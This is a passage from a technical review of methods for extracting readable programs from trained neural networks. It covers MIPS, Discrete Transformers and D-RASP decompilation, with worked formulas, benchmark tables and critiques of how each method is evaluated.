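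Friedman and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They argue that the programs are easy to interpret because a reader can trace each variable and use a debugger, but they also ask whether larger programs are easier to understand than ordinary transformers. Their sorting program, about 300 lines without the classifier's weights, relies on many heuristics. For example, one head checks for a 1 near the start of the output and a 4 further along, and adjusts the scores accordingly. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading complex programs as collections of understandable features instead of as single algorithms. Oosterlaar and colleagues found the sorting program's logic hard to understand, although they acknowledge having little experience with RASP. Lai-Dang and colleagues concede that complexity can make even their shorter programs harder to understand.

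Programs for text are also hard to read because the values of their variables have uninformative names. In the program for named entity recognition, one head copies a variable from the previous word, and one value of that variable makes a place name more likely. Friedman and colleagues explain this by noting that the value covers prepositions such as "at" and "In", but it also covers "Saturday" and "match". The value is named only `V03` in the code, so a reader has to guess what these words have in common.

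Better training would not necessarily produce readable programs. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct frequency-ranking program by hand within the same restrictions. It needs only two layers, but it does the ranking with a lookup table whose size grows roughly as $N^V$ for inputs of length $N$ with $V$ different symbols. With length 8 and 6 symbols, the table has about 260,000 entries. They don't claim that this is the smallest solution, but a network that learned it would make no mistakes and still be very tedious to read.

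## Turning small recurrent networks into Python: MIPS

Transformer Programs are easy to convert because training restricts what the network can learn. Michaud and colleagues instead trained small recurrent networks without such restrictions and looked for discrete structure afterwards. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a network on examples of a task and outputs a Python program without human inspection.

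In these networks, one small MLP, $f$, updates the hidden state after each input, and another, $g$, computes the output from the hidden state. The program MIPS generates always has the same loop, so MIPS only has to find the variables in the hidden state, their initial values, and formulas that can replace $f$ and $g$.

### Finding and simplifying the network

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can do the task. Five numbers describe a network's size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of $f$ and of $g$. This gives about 75 million possible sizes, which MIPS ranks from simplest to most complex. It trains five networks at each size it tries, each from a different random starting point, and accepts the size if at least one network gets every answer right on 65,536 test examples. It tries larger sizes until one works, then searches backwards for a smaller one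 that also works.

The resulting sizes often make sense. The smallest network that could output the number from $k$ steps earlier needed $k+1$ hidden numbers, enough to remember the current number and the $k$ before it. The smallest network that could add two binary numbers needed two hidden numbers.

Even the smallest networks have weights that look random, partly because the same computation can be written in many coordinate systems. Suppose $f$ is linear, so that $h_i = Wh_{i-1} + Vx_i + b$, and $g$ begins by multiplying $h$ by a matrix $U$. For any invertible matrix $A$, the replacements

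$$h' = Ah,\quad W' = AWA^{-1},\quad V' = AV,\quad b' = Ab,\quad U' = UA^{-1}$$

leave every output unchanged. Training ends up in an arbitrary coordinate system, and MIPS looks for a simple one in five steps:

1. Rescale the hidden state so that it varies equally in all directions. This only makes the next step more numerically stable.
2. Make $W$ as close to diagonal as possible (its Jordan normal form), so that the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible.
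3. Use the remaining freedom to simplify $V$, which brings in the input.
4. Remove any part of the constant $b$ that has no effect on later hidden states, and adjust $g$ to compensate.
5. Round every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

For a nonlinear $f$, MIPS computes $W$ as though the nonlinearities were absent.

These steps made a large difference for a network that adds up the last five numbers. Without them, MIPS produced a correct program with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With them, it produced these formulas:

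```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
y = a+b+c+d+e
```

The second version simply stores the last five numbers and adds them.

### From hidden states to formulas

The next step assumes that the hidden state stores either whole numbers or bits. If it stores whole numbers, its possible values should lie on a regular grid, or lattice. MIPS uses what Michaud and colleagues call an integer autoencoder to find a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ such that each hidden state is approximately

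$$h_i = Ak_i + b,$$

where $k_i$ is a list of whole numbers.

Suppose a single hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, so their greatest common divisor is 1.5. Subtracting an offset of 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method works even though no hidden state corresponds to 3.

In two dimensions, the lattice consists of identical parallelograms, and MIPS compares areas instead of gaps. Any parallelogram built from lattice steps has a whole-number multiple of the smallest cell's area, so the greatest common divisor of the areas gives the area of that cell. Real hidden states are noisy, so MIPS treats remainders below a set tolerance as zero. It tries many tolerances and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the whole numbers and the leftover errors.

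If $f$ is linear, MIPS can compute the lattice directly from the weights. An input $x$ changes the hidden state by $Vx$ immediately, by $WVx$ one step later, by $W^2Vx$ two steps later, and so on. In a network that adds the last two numbers, only $Vx$ and $WVx$ are noticeably different from zero, so the hidden state must store two whole numbers.

Bits appear as clusters instead. When Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 hidden states from the binary addition network, the points formed four tight clusters, enough to encode two bits. There are 24 ($4!$) ways to label four clusters as 00, 01, 10 and 11. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. Here, one bit is the latest digit of the answer and the other is the carry.

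MIPS can now write the network as a lookup table, which makes it a finite-state machine like the automata that earlier researchers extracted. Two stored bits and two input digits give 16 rows. The previous answer digit turns out not to matter, so the table depends only on the old carry `b` and the new digits `c` and `d`:

| Number of 1s among `b`, `c` and `d` | New answer digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
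| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last step is symbolic regression. For bits, MIPS can always write a formula that lists every row with an output of 1. For the carry, this would be "(`c` and `d` but not `b`) or (`b` and `d` but not `c`)", and so on through four cases. But the order of the three bits makes no difference here, so MIPS can also use their sum, which gives the much shorter formula `b+c+d>1`. The finished program sets the answer digit `a` and the carry `b` to 0, then loops over the ten pairs of digits. For each pair, it updates both variables with these two formulas and outputs the new `a`:

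```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", so `next_a` is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The lists begin with the lowest digit. To add 3 and 7, for instance, the program goes through these steps:

| Step | Digits `c` and `d` | Carry in | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
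| 4 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer, read from the bottom up, is 1010, which is binary for 10. The network had learned the ripple-carry method, the binary version of the addition that children learn at school.

For whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it checks every formula of up to six symbols against 100 data points. The symbols can be variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. If no formula fits, MIPS still prints a program, but the program gives wrong answers.

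Michaud and colleagues also translated the addition program by hand into Dafny, a language for formal verification, and proved it correct. They say the proof covers any binary numbers, but the Dafny code fixes the length at ten digits. That leaves only about a million ($2^{20}$) pairs of inputs, so they could have shown the same thing by running the program on all of them.

### Results on 62 tasks

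Michaud and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of whole numbers into another list. MIPS solved 32, and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, GPT-4 solved 11 that MIPS did not, and 19 defeated both. The journal version of the paper also lists which part of MIPS handled each task, and the results differ greatly between them:

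| Formulas that MIPS looked for | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Other whole-number formulas | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| None (MIPS not expected to work) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

MIPS is therefore very reliable on linear tasks, such as adding the last few numbers, but solves fewer than a fifth of the tasks that need nonlinear whole-number formulas.

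Some of the successful programs are also harder to read than the addition program. One simulates an object moving under gravity:

```
next_a = a-x+1
next_b = -a+b+x+71
y = b-513
```

The variable `a` starts at 72 and `b` at 513. A reader has to work out that `a` is 72 minus the velocity and `b` is 513 plus the position to see that the lines are the usual rules for updating velocity and position. The program for "and" is worse. It should output 1 when two input bits are both 1, which a programmer would write as `c and d`. Instead, it keeps two state bits and updates one of them with a six-case formula, and some of the cases depend on earlier inputs that can't affect the answer.

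### Why MIPS failed on the other 30

All 30 failures came after training, because the benchmark includes only tasks that a network had learned perfectly. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes. One is that the hidden states are close to a lattice but not close enough. When the task was to subtract the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current number, MIPS got a few entries in the lookup table wrong. A person could guess the formula from the table, but MIPS needs one that fits exactly. The other cause is that some networks store information as continuous quantities, as happened on the three tasks of finding the most frequent number so far.

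The limits of the search probably explain other failures. MIPS could add in base 2 but not in base 3, although the base-3 network was almost as small. In base 3, the natural formula for the answer digit is `(b+c+d)%3`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. This formula has seven symbols, but the search stops at six. MIPS avoided this limit in base 2 because it could treat the digits as bits.

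Labeling clusters also quickly becomes impractical as the number of hidden states grows. MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits, which requires eight hidden states and so has 40,320 ($8!$) possible labelings. It failed on the parity of the last four bits, which requires 16 states and has about 21 trillion labelings.

MIPS solved modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division, when the divisor was 3 but failed for divisors 4 through 8. The hidden states are the likely problem, since the network for division by 3 needed a single hidden number, while the one for division by 8 had 67. Formula length can't explain the failures, because `(b+a)%4` is no longer than `(b+a)%3`.

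Michaud and colleagues included tasks based on minimums, maximums, majorities and absolute values because they expected networks with ReLU to learn these easily. MIPS solved two of the three absolute-value tasks but none of the other five. So a network can learn a task easily and still have hidden states that are hard to turn into code.

### The comparison with GPT-4

The comparison with GPT-4 dates from January 2024, and it was uneven even then. GPT-4 saw one input list and one output list of ten elements each, and had three attempts to write a program. Each recurrent network trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps, which is at least about 41 million examples, counting duplicates. Ten elements may not be enough to determine the task. For example, a program that detects consecutive repeats outputs only zeros if the list contains none.

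Luck also seems to have played a part, since GPT-4 correctly added the last four, five, six and seven numbers but failed with the last two and three. Michaud and colleagues present the 13 tasks as evidence that MIPS and language models complement each other, and do not claim that MIPS is better at programming. They note that language models can write programs far more complicated than any in the benchmark.

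No one appears to have published results for later language models on the 62 tasks. Zhang and colleagues reused many of the tasks, but did so to compare their Discrete Transformer with MIPS. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) reports that researchers usually ask language models to write programs from descriptions in words and less often from examples, which may be one reason for the lack of results.

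Models have improved greatly at finding rules from examples since then. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test this ability, GPT-4 scored close to zero, GPT-4o scored 5 percent, and OpenAI's later o3 did far better. Researchers have also found better ways to use the models, such as sampling many candidate programs and keeping one that reproduces all the examples, which *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024) describes. With this method and more than one pair of lists, a current model would probably solve most of the 62 tasks, since the programs are only a few lines long.

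### Is the network a detour?

This raises an objection to using MIPS to write programs. Someone with enough examples to train a network could instead give some of them to a language model and test its code on the rest. Training the network would then add a step that takes a lot of compute and introduces several ways to fail.

Michaud and colleagues answer that MIPS doesn't depend on human code, so it could discover algorithms that nobody has written down. Gradient descent can also use errors to improve a solution gradually, whereas many other methods have to search through possible programs. The argument is reasonable in principle, but the benchmark doesn't test it. Michaud and colleagues chose the tasks, and the programs MIPS recovered implement familiar algorithms. MIPS also relies on human choices about what a program can contain, including the loop, the list of operations and the assumption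 that hidden states store bits or whole numbers. It would miss an algorithm that didn't fit these choices, even if the network had learned it. Although Michaud and colleagues call their approach "search-free", MIPS searches through network sizes, cluster labels and formulas.

The journal version emphasizes a different goal, turning AI models into code that can be formally verified. If the aim is only to get verified code, having a language model write it is again more direct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), co-written by Max Tegmark of the MIPS team, tested how often language models could write code and prove that it met a formal specification. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny but only 27 percent in Lean. Each task gave the model a formal specification, which MIPS doesn't need.

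The objection is much weaker when the network already exists and people want to know what it does. Code that a language model writes for the same task might use a different algorithm and would not contain the network's mistakes. A language model could instead query the network and try to reproduce its answers. *CodeARC* (2025) runs a similar test, in which models query a hidden function and check their code against it. But querying the network is a pedagogical method, like TREPAN, and would not show how the network computes its answers. MIPS uses the network's internal states, so the case for it is stronger as a decompiler than as a programming tool. However, it has only decompiled networks that it trained itself and made as small as possible. A developer can't apply that first step to an existing model, because training a smaller replacement would produce a different network.

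### Why the hidden states must be few and discrete

Any recurrent network that reads short lists of bits has a finite number of hidden states, because there are finitely many such lists. For lists of up to ten bits, the network could have a different hidden state for each of the 2,047 possible lists, including the empty one. A lookup table of those states would be exact but useless. MIPS works only if the network uses the same state for many different inputs.

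In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) help explain when this happens. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to compute parity on every string of up to ten bits, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each string. Once the network fitted its training data, the states began to merge, until the automaton was finite. At that point the network also became accurate on much longer strings, including some of 10,000 bits.

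Their explanation is that when two hidden states are close together and should produce the same outputs, gradient descent can reduce the error fastest by moving them even closer. In their theory, two states merge only if they should produce the same output after every possible continuation. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged in their experiment met this condition. The theory also requires enough training data and small initial weights for states to merge.

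This suggests that a large network can be simple inside if its task requires few states, and parity requires only two. But language requires many. Two different passages rarely call for exactly the same predictions about what follows, so a language model is unlikely to represent them identically. Even if its state consisted of bits, 20 bits would allow about a million clusters, too many for MIPS to try every labeling.

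Transformers pose another difficulty because their attention heads can attend to every earlier position, so there is no single fixed-size hidden state to tabulate. Michaud and colleagues list transformers, larger networks and continuous variables as directions for future work.

Superposition would also undermine the search for a lattice. Michaud and colleagues found that their networks usually stored $n$ whole numbers in $n$ dimensions, but along slanted directions. The integer autoencoder can undo the slant because there are as many dimensions as variables. If a network stores more than $n$ variables in $n$ dimensions, there may be no lattice. Suppose one hidden number stores two unrestricted whole numbers as $k_1 + \sqrt{2}\,k_2$. Every pair gives a different value, but some values are arbitrarily close together, so there is no smallest gap from which MIPS could recover $k_1$ and $k_2$.

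## Reading formulas from a Discrete Transformer

Zhang and colleagues extract formulas from transformers instead of recurrent networks, and avoid superposition by changing the architecture. In their Discrete Transformer, every intermediate value is a single number stored in its own place, so they can apply symbolic regression to one small part of the network at a time.

### Copying numbers and combining them

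The residual stream at each position is a list of numbers that starts with the input. As in Transformer Programs, each component appends its result to the list and uses learned switches, which become discrete during training, to select the numbers it reads.

An attention head reads one number as its query and one as its key. Two single numbers are too little for a useful comparison, so the head first expands them into vectors $q$ and $k$ of length $d$. From position $i$, it then copies a number from position

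$$j^* = \arg\max_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{i-j}\right),$$

where $b$ is a learned bonus that depends only on distance. A head with a large bonus at distance 1 always copies from the previous position. A head can also choose by content, for example by giving larger numbers higher scores. In either case it ends up copying one number unchanged.

The nonlinear arithmetic happens in sub-networks, which are tiny MLPs that normally take two numbers and output one. Because they are so small, the network has to split a complicated function into simple steps. The final output is a weighted sum of everything in the list.

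### From parts to a program

Extraction takes a few minutes to a few tens of minutes and has three stages:

1. Test each head against two patterns. If its attention falls mostly on one distance, it copies from a fixed offset. If it usually picks the largest or smallest number among the last few, it is a maximum or minimum over a window.
2. Record each sub-network's inputs and outputs, and use symbolic regression to find a short formula that fits them.
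3. Start from the output, drop numbers with very small weights, and replace each remaining number with its definition until only the original inputs are left.

Some heads match neither pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that on their tasks these heads were redundant or had almost no effect, so the program can leave them out.

The parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, is a good example. With the array handling removed, the extracted code is:

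```
V0 = current bit
V1 = previous bit
V2 = previous bit
V3 = (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Both heads learned to copy the previous bit, so `V1` and `V2` are the same. Writing $x_t$ for the current bit and $x_{t-1}$ for the previous one, and multiplying out the brackets, gives

$$V_3 \approx 3.57\,x_t x_{t-1} - 1.46\,x_t - 1.46\,x_{t-1} - 0.01.$$

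Substituting this into the last line gives

$$y_t \approx 0.99\,x_t + 0.99\,x_{t-1} - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1} + 0.01,$$

and rounding the coefficients leaves

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}.$$

| Current bit | Previous bit | Printed code | Rounded formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0 |

The formula is correct for all four pairs.

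Other programs are harder to read. The program extracted for "and" contains a fraction with the second bit minus 0.52 in the denominator, where a programmer would multiply the two bits. The program is correct to within 0.01 on all four pairs, but a reader would have to try the inputs to recognize it as "and".

Program length also depends on network size. For two-bit parity, a network with one layer, one head and one sub-network gave 25 lines. A network with four layers, each with eight heads and eight sub-networks, gave 102 lines for the same function because many parts did the same job. For one oversized network, penalizing large output weights cut the program from 85 lines to 42.

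### Results

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 24 discrete tasks, using a million examples each and normally lists of ten elements. Accuracy was 1.00 on 20 of them. The other four were:

| Task | Accuracy | Training loss | Solved by MIPS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 112 | No |
| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | No |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | 0.02 | No |
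| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.02 | Yes |

The training loss (mean squared error) was below 0.001 on the other 20 tasks, so the four failures seem to have begun in training, before formula extraction. With MIPS, all the failures came after training.

Zhang and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of MIPS, which is fair for the 24 tasks they used. Of these, 22 come from the list of 62 that Michaud and colleagues published, and MIPS had already solved 19 of the 22. The Discrete Transformer did not reach perfect accuracy on any of the other three. MIPS had solved only 13 of the 40 tasks left out, which include finding the most frequent number, recognizing palindromes, and modular addition with divisors from 4 to 8.

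The Discrete Transformer has a clearer advantage on continuous quantities. Zhang and colleagues added five such tasks: an exponential moving average, the height of a falling object, a damped oscillator, and two called linear drop and quadratic drop. The training loss was below 0.0001 on all five. MIPS can't handle these tasks because it needs states that form clusters or a lattice, and a moving average, for instance, can take any value in a range. But the moving average's rule is a fixed mix of the newest number and the previous average, so a method that looks for the rule directly, without listing states first, can find it.

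### Two ways to find a maximum

For the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally learned a formula that uses ReLU:

$$\max(x_t, x_{t-1}) = x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

If the previous number is 3 and the current one is 5, this gives 3 + 2 = 5. If the order is reversed, the ReLU term is zero and the answer is still 5.

Zhang and colleagues then removed all the sub-networks and retrained the model. It could no longer calculate the maximum this way, but it still solved the task. Both heads learned to attend to the larger of the last two numbers and copy it.

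They did something similar with a simulated spring. The usual program computes each answer $y_i$ from the two answers before it and the current input $x_i$:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} - y_{i-2} + x_i.$$

When they hid the last two answers from the network, it found a different rule:

$$y_i = -y_{i-3} + x_i + x_{i-1}.$$

The two rules are equivalent. Applying the first rule to $y_{i-1}$ gives $y_{i-2} - y_{i-3} + x_{i-1}$, and substituting this into the first rule cancels $y_{i-2}$.

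Zhang and colleagues present this as a useful form of control, since a scientist may want a law written in particular variables. It also means that the training data did not determine the algorithm, because the same examples led to different programs depending on which parts the network had and what information was available to it.

### What the tasks leave out

For cumulative tasks, the network receives its earlier answers as part of the input. It can therefore compute cumulative parity, which covers all the bits so far, by taking the parity of just two bits, the previous answer and the new bit. For the cumulative sum, the extracted program just adds the previous answer to the new number.

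The code finds the new number by looking nine positions back. This works because the ten inputs come before the answers, so when the program computes an answer, the matching input is nine positions before the previous answer. With 20 inputs the distance would be 19, and the program would read the wrong element. Its rule for updating the sum is correct, but the fixed distance limits it to lists of ten.

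The format may also explain some of the failures. For balanced parentheses, the answer is 0 after both "(" and "((". If the next symbol is ")", the answer should become 1 in the first case and stay 0 in the second. The previous answer doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the network has to work out the depth from the earlier symbols. Division by 3 has the same difficulty, because the digits of the answer don't directly show the current remainder.

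Without the earlier answers, the network would need more layers for longer inputs. If its heads copy from fixed offsets and its sub-networks read two numbers each, a number can combine at most two bits after one layer, four after two, and eight after three. The parity of ten bits therefore takes at least four layers. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) notes more generally that if every head attends to a single position, no transformer of fixed depth can compute parity for strings of every length.

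Even three bits cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues found that the parity of three bits failed when each sub-network could read only two numbers. Written as a formula, it is

$$a + b + c - 2ab - 2ac - 2bc + 4abc,$$

and no sum of functions of two bits can produce the last term. A second layer could do so in principle, but training would have to find that solution.

Attention does little beyond routing in this design. A head can't average over the whole input, and Zhang and colleagues say that averaging, or looking up a value by its key, would require new types of head. Ordinary transformers don't have this limit. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained standard transformers to decide which of two symbols is more common. The networks learned the task and succeeded on longer inputs than they were trained on, although theories that assume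 hard attention predict that the task should be difficult.

Zhang and colleagues also tailored the choice of formulas to the tasks, giving the symbolic regression extra operations, such as ReLU, for the nonlinear ones. They acknowledge that the method suits only problems that break down into steps with few inputs, and that giving up superposition reduces the capacity that a language model would need. The high scores are therefore evidence that the method can recover the kind of rules it was built to express, but much weaker evidence of how often learned algorithms have that form.

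### Does the formula apply to an ordinary transformer?

Even in a Discrete Transformer, an extracted formula can match a sub-network's outputs without showing how the sub-network computes them. The parity formula multiplies two bits, but a small ReLU network can't multiply exactly over a continuous range because its output is piecewise linear. Symbolic regression only had to match four points, and $|x_t - x_{t-1}|$ fits them just as well. If both inputs were 0.5, the extracted formula would give 0.5 and the absolute difference would give 0. This discrepancy doesn't matter to an auditor if the inputs are always bits, because the formula is then correct in every possible case. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly distinguishes between listing an MLP's outputs for all inputs and explaining how the MLP produces them.

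Adding modulo 3 is a clearer case. If $s$ is the previous answer plus the new number, the extracted program is approximately

$$y = 0.155\,s + 0.90 - \frac{0.66}{s+0.59} - \frac{0.56}{s-2.53}.$$

For $s$ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives the correct remainders, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1, to within about 0.01. No other values of $s$ can occur if each new number is 0, 1 or 2. For $s = 5$, it gives about 1.33 instead of 2, because the program uses a curve that passes close to those five points and has no remainder operation.

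Ordinary networks trained on modular addition do something quite different. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two of their algorithms. In the Clock algorithm, the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, so totals that are too large wrap around as they do on a clock face. In the Pizza algorithm, the network places the two numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle and takes the point halfway between them:

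$$\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{k(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

where $k$ sets how far apart neighboring numbers are on the circle. This point lies on the line at half the angle of the sum, and the MLP then doubles the angle. Small changes in the width of the network or the strength of its attention can switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks use several imperfect copies of Pizza at once.

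Researchers disagree about how fundamental this difference is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the various solutions. Even if it does, the Discrete Transformer's program, which contains no angles, uses a different algorithm.

An ordinary transformer may not learn a parity algorithm that could be compared with the Discrete Transformer's. When Altabaa and colleagues trained standard four-layer transformers to compute the parity of a whole string in one pass, the networks failed to fit even their training data. The Discrete Transformer got its perfect score on cumulative parity, an easier version of the problem in which the earlier answers are available.

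The formulas may partly match what ordinary transformers do on simpler steps. Heads in ordinary transformers often concentrate on very few positions, so "copy the previous token" may describe some of them well, but two patterns would not cover the rest. Hayes and colleagues used a much more varied library of programs to imitate attention in language models, and could replace 30 to 40 percent of the heads before performance on question answering suffered. An extracted formula is best treated as a hypothesis about an ordinary transformer trained on the same task, to be tested by examining that transformer's own weights and activations.

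## Decompiling ordinarily trained transformers: D-RASP

Huang and colleagues decompile ordinary transformers starting from the network's own weights. Research on length generalization, or success on inputs longer than any in training, gave them a theoretical reason to expect that some of these networks would contain short programs.

### The length-generalization conjecture

Transformers generalize to longer inputs on some tasks but not on others, and making the network bigger often doesn't help. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) mentions models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters that trained on sums of up to 15 digits but couldn't add 20-digit numbers.

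They trace one explanation to a 2024 conjecture by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues that transformers generalize to longer inputs on a task if and only if a short program in a variant of RASP solves it. Such a program is the same for every input length, so a network that learned it from short inputs would also be correct on long ones.

In 2025 a group that included Huang made the conjecture more precise with C-RASP, or counting RASP. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count how many positions so far meet some condition, and compare sums of these counts. For example, let "a" be an opening bracket and "b" a closing one. A string is properly nested and never more than four brackets deep if

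$$0 \le \#a - \#b \le 4 \ \text{ at every position}, \qquad \#a = \#b \ \text{ at the end},$$

where $\#a$ is the number of a's so far. The group proved that under an idealized training procedure, transformers generalize to longer inputs on every language that has a C-RASP program.

The proof doesn't say how long the training strings must be. Yang and colleagues showed that no algorithm can calculate this length from a limit on the program's size if programs can count things that themselves depend on counts, as the bracket program does. Two fairly small programs can agree on all strings up to an enormous length and then differ on a longer one. If attention also uses a fixed number of bits, strings of exponential length are enough. A network that is right on every string up to length 150 could therefore fail on longer ones.

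The theory also leaves open what trained networks contain. A network might generalize without using the program described in the theory, just as Weiss and colleagues' sorting network seems to have used a different algorithm from the one they wrote. Huang and colleagues wanted to find out by extracting the programs.

### Rewriting the network exactly

The target language is D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. It keeps RASP's `select`, `aggregate` and elementwise operations, but a selector contains graded scores instead of yes-or-no entries, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights with softmax, as a real attention head does. Another operation, `project`, turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens. Huang and colleagues proved that D-RASP programs that round their results, restrict their constants in a certain way and don't use positions compute exactly the same functions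 as C-RASP programs.

Layer normalization gets in the way of an exact translation. It subtracts the average from a vector and then divides by the vector's standard deviation, which is different for every input. If one head writes a large number to the residual stream, the division shrinks what every other component has written, so the components' contributions can't be followed separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the changing divisor:

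$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta.$$

The right-hand side is linear apart from the added constant, so it can be merged into the neighboring weight matrices. To support the assumption, Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to run without the changing divisor, with little loss in performance. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but Huang and colleagues keep the weights fixed at this stage and learn only the constants, which is a stricter test of whether the original network depends on the divisor.

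With this assumption, attention splits into readable parts. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$. Here $t_i$ is a list with a 1 in the slot for the current token and 0 elsewhere, $p_i$ does the same for the position, and the matrices $E$ and $P$ contain the learned token and position vectors. If $Q$ and $K$ are a head's query and key matrices, its score for attending from position $i$ to position $s$ is

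$$(Et_i+Pp_i)^{\top}Q^{\top}K\,(Et_s+Pp_s).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and each one becomes a selector.

| Query | Key | Matrix | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | $E^{\top}Q^{\top}KE$ | How strongly an "a" attends to a "b" |
| Token | Position | $E^{\top}Q^{\top}KP$ | How strongly an "a" attends to position 4 |
| Position | Token | $P^{\top}Q^{\top}KE$ | How strongly position 5 attends to a "b" |
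| Position | Position | $P^{\top}Q^{\top}KP$ | How strongly position 5 attends to position 4 |

The rows and columns of these matrices stand for tokens and positions, whatever the size of the residual stream. This avoids the problem that individual numbers in the stream have no particular meaning. Rotating the stream and adjusting $E$, $P$, $Q$ and $K$ to match would leave the four matrices unchanged.

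The head then uses its combined scores to compute two averages, one of the tokens and one of the positions. A one-layer network with one head therefore needs 13 lines, not counting a constant term: four selectors, two `aggregate` lines, one elementwise operation for the MLP, five `project` lines (for the two original variables, the two averages and the MLP's output), and one line that adds everything up.

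Deeper networks are much worse because every head in the next layer handles each of these variables separately. With four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every variable, so 2 variables become 10. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into one function per variable, which doubles the number to 20. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by 10, and each head needs a selector for every pair of variables.

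| Layer | Variables before the layer | Selectors in the layer | Variables after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

This is why the program for the most-frequent-character network has 16,201,616 lines. Nearly 99 percent of them are selectors in the last layer. The one-layer version of the network needs only 56 lines.

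### Pruning and naming the operations

Most of these lines have little effect on the output. Huang and colleagues find the ones that matter by intervening on the network. To test a connection between two components, they replace what the first sends to the second with a constant, which carries no information because it is the same for every input and position. They learn the constant that disrupts the network least. If the network still behaves the same way, they can remove the connection.

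They test all the connections together instead of one at a time. Each connection $e$ has a probability $\theta_e$ of staying, and gradient descent adjusts these probabilities to minimize

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned}) + \lambda \sum_e \theta_e.$$

The first term measures how far the pruned network's predictions are from the original's, and the second is the expected number of remaining connections. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter but less faithful program. During training, a connection often carries a random blend of the real signal and the constant, which makes the objective smooth enough for gradient descent. The constants that replace the layer-normalization divisors are learned in the same run.

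The first stage prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs. Each cut can remove thousands of lines at once, so there is no need to write out all 16 million. The second stage unfolds what is left into separate paths through the network, and the third prunes individual selectors.

To explain the remaining MLPs and matrices, Huang and colleagues try to replace them with primitives, which are standard operations from a library. The primitives for MLPs include leaving a vector unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. Those for selectors include attending to the same token and attending to the position just before. To test an MLP primitive, they apply it to the MLP's inputs and fit the matrix that best maps the results to the MLP's real outputs. They then put the replacement into the network and measure match accuracy again.

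Most operations in the published programs did not match any primitive in the library. Primitives replaced 34 percent of the selectors, 30 percent of the `project` matrices and 19 percent of the MLPs. The researchers simplified the other matrices by pushing their entries toward zero and whole numbers, and interpreted the other operations by looking at heat maps and sample inputs. The method produces the program automatically, but people did much of the explaining.

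The missing primitives also make some programs less general. The rule "attend to the previous position" works for inputs of any length, but a learned position matrix only has entries up to the network's maximum length, so a program that still contains one is partly a lookup table.

### Which networks could be decompiled

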